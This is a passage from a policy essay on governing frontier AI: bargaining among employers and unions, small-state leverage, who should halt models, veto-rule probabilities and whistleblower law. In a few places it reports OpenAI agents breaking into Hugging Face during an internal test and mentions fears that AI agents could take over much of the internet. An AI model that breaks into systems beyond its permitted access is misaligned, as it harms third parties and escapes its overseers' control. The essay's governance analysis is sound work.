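Corporatism also needs an organised workforce, and the leading laboratories barely have one. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have a recognised union. The Alphabet Workers Union, which is open to staff and contractors of Google's parent company, had about 1,400 members in 2023, when the company had more than 180,000 employees. In 2025 about 300 people at Google DeepMind's London office, out of around 2,000 staff in Britain, reportedly sought to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because of the company's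 military contracts.

Only about 6 percent of American private-sector workers belong to a union. Where a union is recognised, American law requires employers to bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, but generally not over which products to sell. An AI company could therefore lawfully refuse to discuss the release of a dangerous model with its union.

AI researchers can exert pressure without a union because they are hard to replace. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. This was probably the most effective collective action in the industry's history, but it reversed a decision by the board responsible for keeping the company to its mission, and many of the employees had shares whose value depended on the outcome.

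Other employees have used their position to warn the public. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a right to speak about risks without retaliation. The AI Office's whistleblower channel and the Paris Call both respond to such demands. Whistleblowers can reveal that a company has broken a commitment, but they cannot negotiate a better one or promise that their colleagues will accept it.

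European law provides limited scope for negotiated rules. Dutch companies with at least 50 employees, including subsidiaries of foreign companies, must have a works council. Such a council could ask how a developer treats its staff in Amsterdam, but it would have little influence over a training run that managers in San Francisco had approved.

### Can negotiators keep pace?

The EU's code missed its original deadline by ten weeks. It still took only about nine months to negotiate, which is quick for a text with nearly 1,000 participants. But the AI Office could not enforce the underlying rules until August 2026, 22 months after the talks began. For models already on the market when the rules first applied, enforcement starts a year after that.

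In September 2026 Amodei feared that, within 6 to 12 months, a group of badly behaved AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet. A similar negotiation that began that month would not produce enforceable rules until July 2028. Legislation is not obviously faster. Amodei (2026) points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act, while AI took only four years to go from struggling with a single line of code to writing most of the leading developers' code.

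Small groups of companies can move much faster. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures within a few weeks of Pachocki's proposal. The two scientists could act quickly because they needed no consent from outside their own companies, but that also means their exchange binds no one.

Long mutual dependence could make up for slow procedures, because parties who expect to meet for decades can trust each other to settle the details later. Dutch employers and unions have negotiated in the SER since 1950. The Frontier Model Forum is three years old, and several of its members hope to make the others' products obsolete. Developers depend on European customers, who increasingly depend on them, but neither has to deal with the other the way Dutch employers have to deal with Dutch workers.

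### What can a small state threaten?

All but a few of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so the Netherlands and the Nordic countries have to look for influence elsewhere in the industry. The most impressive example is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that chipmakers need for the most advanced chips. The Dutch government decides whether ASML may export the machines, and has kept them out of China since 2019.

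But it did so under heavy American pressure, and would find it much harder to use the same power against American developers. ASML sells to chipmakers, not to AI companies. To deprive OpenAI of chips, the Netherlands would have to refuse machines to factories in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States, which also supply phone and car makers. The factories could keep using the machines they have, so the shortage would take a long time to appear.

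The United States could also retaliate at once by blocking exports of the light source for ASML's machines, which the company builds in San Diego. Germany would have a say too, because the machines depend on mirrors from the German company Zeiss. The threat is not very credible, because carrying it out would ruin the Netherlands' most valuable company and anger the country's main military ally.

Dutch negotiators might not want to limit frontier AI companies. ASML invested €1.3 billion in the AI developer Mistral in 2025 and became its largest shareholder. A Dutch employers' federation discussing limits on frontier AI would have to consider the interests of a member that sells machines for making AI chips and owns part of a developer. Mildenberger's work on climate policy suggests that workers and owners in an industry facing such limits could both resist the costs.

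In the autumn of 2025, the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, because it feared that the company's knowledge would leave Europe. China retaliated by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, and European carmakers began to run short of chips. The Dutch government suspended its order within two months.

Data centres give a small state a more ordinary kind of influence. Norway and Sweden have cheap, clean electricity, and in July 2025 OpenAI announced plans for a large data centre near Narvik in northern Norway. Before a company builds, it can make countries compete for the investment. Afterwards it can't move what it has built, so the government can ask for more. The economist Raymond Vernon called this shift in bargaining power the obsolescing bargain.

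AI data centres fit this pattern only partly. The building and power connection stay, but a company can ship the chips elsewhere or train its next model in another country. A government would therefore do best to agree safety conditions, such as incident reports and access for inspectors, before it grants the permit. It should expect to win only modest conditions, because a developer that finds them too strict will build somewhere else, such as Texas.

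A vote in the EU is probably worth more than either. Most EU laws need the support of 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the population. The Netherlands has about 4 percent. Together with Sweden, Denmark and Finland it has about 9 percent, and blocking a law takes more than 35 percent. But the four can propose amendments and look for allies, and any changes they win apply to a market of 450 million people. Norway usually has to adopt EU market rules without a vote.

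Governments are also large customers. The Dutch and Nordic governments could agree to buy AI for hospitals and tax offices only from developers that allow independent testing. Large employers could do the same through their federations if competition law permitted it. These conditions wouldn't stop a developer that cares more about building the most powerful model than about these sales, but they would cost little and wouldn't need US approval.

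None of these measures can control a model whose weights, the numbers that determine how it works, are already public. DeepSeek and Alibaba release many of their models this way. Anyone can copy such a model, and users can remove its safeguards. The Paris Call mentions this risk but proposes no remedy. European law can stop companies from selling services based on the model, but it can't recall the copies.

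### Could a few frightened companies agree more easily?

Frontier AI has a great advantage over most industries in negotiating rules because so few companies matter. Six companies have only 15 bilateral relationships to manage, and their leaders all know one another. Altman and Musk have feuded publicly for years, yet *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that both responded favourably to Amodei's September plan.

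The companies also say they are afraid. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Employers at Wassenaar feared a long recession but did not fear for their lives. Public alarm has already had an effect, since the White House Accord and the Paris Call both came within four months of the Hugging Face break-in.

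The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows that such an agreement can work. A few chemical companies made most of the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, and the largest, DuPont, came to support international controls before governments signed the protocol. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so producers there could not simply take over the market. But DuPont expected to sell the substitutes, whereas AI developers have no safer product that would earn as much as the most powerful model.

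Ayres and Braithwaite's game between regulators and firms helps show the effect of rivalry between developers. With the same payoffs as before, each of two developers gets 4 if both slow down and 5 if it races alone. They can keep cooperating as long as each values the next round more than a third as much as the current one.

If racing alone is instead worth 7, because a more capable model helps to build the next one, the required weight rises to three-quarters. At 8 it reaches 1, and this kind of cooperation breaks down however much the companies care about the future. Fear of disaster has the opposite effect because it makes racing less attractive. Which effect is larger depends on whether a company believes that winning would make it safer or only richer, and most developers seem to believe that the world is better off if they win.

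Secrecy makes cooperation even harder, because a company can't respond to cheating it hasn't noticed. Embedded evaluators would help even if they had no power to stop anything, because they could tell each company that its rivals were keeping their promises. That is often what a company most needs to know before accepting a delay.

The developers' willingness to negotiate could also make legislation easier to pass. A company that already pays for safeguards gains from a law that makes its competitors pay too. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make its accord binding. That change would meet less resistance from companies that had already agreed to the terms.

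The leading companies would then strongly influence where the limits were set. Karpf objects to letting Amodei decide how fast the industry should go, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. A company in the lead has an honest reason to want everyone to slow down, and would also profit from a speed limit that kept its rivals behind.

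## Which decisions should be negotiated, and which left to an independent regulator?

Employers and unions can reasonably negotiate how to share the gains and losses from frontier AI, but an independent regulator should decide whether a company may release a particular model. Employers and unions can also help set the acceptable level of risk, collect incident reports and write technical standards, as long as they cannot stop the regulator from halting a model. The number of bodies that must agree to a halt also matters a great deal. The same three bodies could halt 94 percent of dangerous projects if any one of them could order a halt, but only 22 percent if all three had to agree.

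### Dividing the tasks

| Task | Who should have the final say | What employers and unions can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Setting acceptable risk | Parliament | What people would accept, and in return for what |
| Gathering information | Regulator | Incident reports from workplaces |
| Writing technical standards | Regulator | Drafts, and knowledge of what is practical |
| Permitting or halting a model | Regulator | Warnings, and plans for replacing the model |
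| Investigating incidents | Investigators who did not approve the model | Witnesses and an observer |
| Sharing gains and losses | Employers and unions | The agreement itself |

No test can show how much risk a society should accept. Negotiation can reveal what people want in return for accepting a risk, and a limit that both employers and unions support would probably survive a change of government. But in the earlier worked example, negotiators for a small country would accept a chance of disaster 100 times higher than a body that counted all the harm would. Parliament also answers to national voters, so the regulator's mandate should include a duty to count foreign victims. Setting the limit at European level would help even without that duty. The EU has roughly a sixth of the world economy. If it bore a sixth of the damage and received the whole gain, it would refuse the model when the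 probability of disaster exceeded about 0.2 percent, compared with 3.4 percent for the small country.

Employers and unions can supply information that a regulator would otherwise miss, because their members use AI in thousands of workplaces. But they may bargain over which incidents to count, or rely on whatever evidence the developer chooses to share. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is meant to prevent the second problem. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that companies design their own safety practices under the law but must disclose the evidence behind them, so that public bodies can check it. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

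A negotiating body in California would still miss some of the most important evidence. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments to the bill removed risk assessments of models in internal use from public disclosure. Companies instead send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Outsiders have good reason to want the assessments, because OpenAI's agents were in an internal test when they broke into Hugging Face.

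Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, recommend voluntary technical standards that companies, experts and other interested groups write by consensus. They call this a "second-best" approach for when ideal governance is out of reach. Consensus works well for questions such as how to record a test so that another laboratory can repeat it, but less well for choosing the pass mark, because developers who must all agree will be tempted to choose one that their current models already meet. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* argues that governments should use the standards process to protect the public interest as well as companies' interests. A regulator could do this by approving or rejecting the negotiated draft, and by writing its own if the parties miss a deadline.

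Few people can write such standards, and they often change employers. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, now works for OpenAI. Regulators should therefore publish a list of who drafted each standard and update it when those people change jobs.

Deciding whether to halt a model is different because a compromise may leave the danger in place. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the European AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and says these may intensify now that it can enforce the rules. Talking first makes sense when a company has submitted a poor document. But if the regulator suspects a catastrophic danger, it should halt the model before talks begin. Employers and unions can then plan how hospitals and other users will switch to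 another system.

An accident investigation also has to establish facts, and compromise would make them less clear. A union observer can still make an embarrassing finding harder to hide, as the Birmingham smallpox case suggests.

Negotiation works best for sharing gains and losses, since a pay settlement halfway between two offers is perfectly good. The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* recommends bargaining for whole industries, because high union membership alone is sometimes not enough. The main danger is a package deal in which a union gets a retraining fund and the company gets a weaker safety test. Separate negotiations with separate deadlines would make such a trade harder.

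### How many bodies should have to agree?

Suppose three bodies examine every AI project. Each has a 60 percent chance of flagging a dangerous project and a 10 percent chance of flagging a safe one, independently of the others.

If any one of the three can halt a project, a dangerous project goes ahead only when all three miss the danger, which has a chance of 0.4³, or 6.4 percent. A safe project goes ahead only when all three clear it, which has a chance of 0.9³, or 73 percent. If a halt needs a majority, the chance of stopping a dangerous project is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³, or 65 percent. If a halt needs all three, the chance is 0.6³, or 22 percent.

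| Who must agree to halt | Dangerous projects halted | Safe projects halted |
|---|---|---|
| Any one body | 94% | 27% |
| Two of the three | 65% | 3% |
| All three | 22% | 0.1% |

Either the top or the bottom row could be called government by consensus. In the top row, all three bodies must agree before a project can proceed, so any one of them can block it, while in the bottom row all three must agree before anyone can stop the project, so any one of them can keep it going. The bodies have the same information in both cases. Dutch officials in effect followed the bottom row when they waited for the experts to agree before cutting gas production in Groningen.

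The law must also specify when a company needs consent. If the rule applied only to public release, a company could train a model and use it internally while the three bodies disagreed. For the most dangerous models, the company should therefore need consent before internal use as well.

The best rule for halting projects depends on how likely a disaster is and what each kind of mistake costs. If 1 in 1,000 projects would end in disaster, letting any one body halt a project is better than requiring a majority when a disaster costs more than about 840 times as much as wrongly halting a safe project. In the worked example, a disaster would cost €50 trillion and a wrongful halt €17 billion, a ratio of about 2,900, so a rule-maker that counted all the harm should give each body a veto. If only 1 in 10,000 projects were dangerous, it should require a majority.

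Negotiators who counted 1 percent of the harm would calculate a ratio of only 29. By that calculation, their best choice would be to require unanimity for a halt, the rule that misses most dangers. The social partners therefore shouldn't choose the decision rule themselves.

If 1 in 1,000 projects were dangerous, a single veto would also halt about 290 safe projects for every dangerous one it caught. Nobody would tolerate this for long if the halts were permanent, but it would be much more reasonable if each lasted only a few weeks while the regulator examined the project closely.

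### When everyone reads the same report

These figures assume that the bodies make mistakes independently. If they instead rely on the same report from the developer and read it the same way, they will be right or wrong together. Every rule will then halt 60 percent of dangerous projects and 10 percent of safe ones, as a single body would, so the two extra bodies will not improve safety.

Real bodies would probably read the report differently. Suppose it contains signs of a danger 75 percent of the time, and each body notices those signs 80 percent of the time, so each still catches 60 percent of dangers. If any one body can halt the project, the three together catch 74 percent. A fourth reader of the same report would add less than half a percentage point, because nobody can notice signs that the developer left out. But a fourth body that ran its own tests and independently caught 60 percent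 of dangers would raise the total to 90 percent.

A union or employers' federation without access to the AI model is a weak safeguard, even if it has a veto. Britain's panel on genetic engineering had the same weakness because it judged experiments largely from the researchers' descriptions. A government with limited money would do better to pay for one independent testing team than for several more seats on a committee.

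### Proposals for combining the two

Carvão, Atir and Ancheva (2025), in *A Dynamic Governance Model for AI*, divide the tasks most explicitly. They interviewed 49 technology executives, policymakers and congressional staff, who agreed that current governance was inadequate but disagreed about what should replace it. Under their proposal, the government would set a goal and then work with industry and civil society to write standards for evaluating AI. Independent auditors would check whether companies meet the standards, and courts, agencies and legislators would decide who is liable for harm. The leadership of the standards body would rotate so that no company could dominate it.

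The main example is a bank's trading system that learns on its own to move prices illegally by placing orders it will later cancel. An auditor discovers this, and the standards body adds a test for it. This is a sensible way to learn from a harm that people can survive and pay for. It would work badly for a catastrophe, because the lesson would come too late and no company could pay the damages.

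*Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (2026), a report for the research institute RAND, deals more directly with severe risks. It draws on published research, interviews and five tabletop exercises. Cibralic, Predd and Girven think governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of transformative AI in time, so they look for steps businesses and civil society can take under existing law.

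In RAND's framework, AI companies manage the technical risks. They might, for example, write safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Large customers, investors and insurers reward developers that do this well. Unions, employers and community groups help with retraining, local resilience and trustworthy information about AI. This is much the same split as in Norway, where unions negotiate about work while others consider the most serious dangers. Because the framework relies on voluntary action, the least careful developer can refuse to take part.

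In *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, Ferreras (2025) proposes giving AI companies' staff far more power. She argues that regulators could make cars safer with seat belt rules because a car has a clear purpose, whereas AI developers keep changing both what they build and what it is for. The staff learn about these changes long before any regulator does. She proposes that the staff elect a second chamber alongside the shareholders' board. The two chambers would choose the top managers together, and each could veto the company's main strategic decisions.

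This goes well beyond German law, which gives workers half the seats on the supervisory boards of large companies but gives the casting vote to a chair chosen by the shareholders' side. Roosevelt Forward's *To Confront AI Monopolies, We Need Worker Power* suggests a milder reform, in which regulators could require companies to put workers on decision-making boards.

Ferreras writes about safety in general rather than catastrophe, but her proposal could help prevent one if releasing a model counted as a strategic decision. The company would then need the consent of staff who understand the model and have their own evidence about it. It is less certain that they would refuse, because staff who own shares, as many OpenAI employees did when they forced Sam Altman's return, might be no more cautious than outside shareholders. Staff should therefore not be the only body with a veto.

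The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* (November 2026) is about AI in the workplace. It argues that workers need much more bargaining power, and that Congress should let states allow workers to bargain over AI with several employers at once, which federal labour law currently prevents. It also considers industry standard boards, public bodies through which workers and employers help set minimum conditions for an industry.

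Several American boards of this kind already exist, but some have little power. Center for Labor and a Just Economy (2025) describes boards for home care workers in Nevada and domestic workers in Seattle that only make recommendations. In Detroit, 150 workers in an industry can petition the city council to create a board. A board like this could limit how a warehouse uses AI to monitor its staff, but it could do nothing about a developer that trained a dangerous model in another state.

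Elizabeth Wilkins, the institute's president, addresses catastrophic risk separately in *Fear Itself* (2026). She rejects the companies' proposals to regulate themselves and calls for public oversight that includes workers and civil society. She also warns that companies can exaggerate danger to keep out competitors. Her proposal would be compatible with an independent regulator, as long as the other participants could raise an alarm but not stop the regulator from ordering a halt.

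### Protecting staff who report dangers

An employee who reports a danger can give a regulator information that the developer's own report leaves out. But the employee may lose their job, and possibly a lot of money. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 when he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

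Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred frontier developers from punishing covered employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself. It also bars contracts that prevent such reports. The law covers employees who work on risk assessment, safety management or incident response, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage (Public.Law, *Labor Code section 1107*).

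These limits could exclude the first person to notice a problem, such as an engineer who trains models but has no safety duties. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the protected group is unclearly defined and that outside evaluators get no protection. The legislature also removed contractors from the bill.

A dispute at OpenAI shows why employees who act as contacts for outside evaluators need protection. In October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers two days after signing the White House Accord. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that one of them had been a contact for an outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. They denied going beyond their duties. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over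 AI risks* (2026) reports that they also accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety.

The published accounts do not show who is right. But SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, and does not list outside evaluators. A researcher who warned an outside evaluator about a catastrophic danger might therefore have no protection under this law, even if the warning were correct.

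A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover more dangers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Institute for Law & AI considers the bill's most important feature to be that it protects warnings about public safety even when the employer has broken no law. The danger must be "substantial and specific", but need not reach California's threshold of 50 victims. The amendment would cover contractors too.

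Sayidali and colleagues still find three gaps in the federal proposals. The proposals would make a secrecy agreement unenforceable against a whistleblower but would not punish a company for imposing one, so employees who don't know their rights might stay silent. They would also leave unpaid outside testers unprotected, and they don't explicitly count taking back an employee's shares as retaliation. California's law is already stronger on secrecy agreements for the staff it covers, because it forbids companies from making them.

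Europe protects a wider group of people. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the EU's whistleblowing directive covers contractors and suppliers, and has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, although some member states may be late in implementing this. Reports to the AI Office can be anonymous. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* says the office should confirm receipt within seven working days and report on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. That is too slow for an emergency, so the office needs a faster procedure for warnings of immediate danger. The directive would probably be hard to enforce against a company that dismissed an engineer in San Francisco.

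### Delay, blurred responsibility and bargaining

Requiring approval from more bodies slows down approval. If each of three bodies has an 80 percent chance of finishing its review within a month, independently of the others, there is only a 51 percent chance that all three will finish in that time. But if any one body can order a halt, adding bodies speeds up halts, because the first to notice a danger can act without waiting for the rest. The delay therefore falls mainly on new releases. Deadlines would limit it, but a missed deadline should not count as consent for a high-risk model.

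Shared responsibility can also make each body less careful. If each of the three expects the others to catch any danger, and its own chance of spotting one falls from 60 to 25 percent, together they will catch only 58 percent of dangers, slightly fewer than one careful regulator would catch alone. After an accident, each could blame the other two. One regulator should therefore answer to parliament for every permission, and the other bodies should publish their own findings so that people can see who missed what.

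The most serious objection to vetoes is that organisations will use them to win concessions unrelated to safety. A union could hold up a safe model until the company guarantees jobs. If any one of the three bodies can veto a project, and one of them blocked 30 percent of safe projects instead of 10 percent, the share of safe projects halted would rise from 27 to 43 percent. Others would also start to treat that body's warnings as bargaining tactics, and might ignore a real one.

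A union could do more harm by withdrawing a justified objection in return for those job guarantees. The company would go ahead with the release and the members would keep their jobs, but the public would still face the danger.

Norway's safety delegates offer a partial precedent, because they can stop dangerous work only until the regulator decides. A union or employers' federation could likewise have the power to halt an AI model for a few weeks on written safety grounds. The regulator should then have to rule on the danger even if the organisation withdrew its objection, so that the organisation could not trade an end to the review for concessions.
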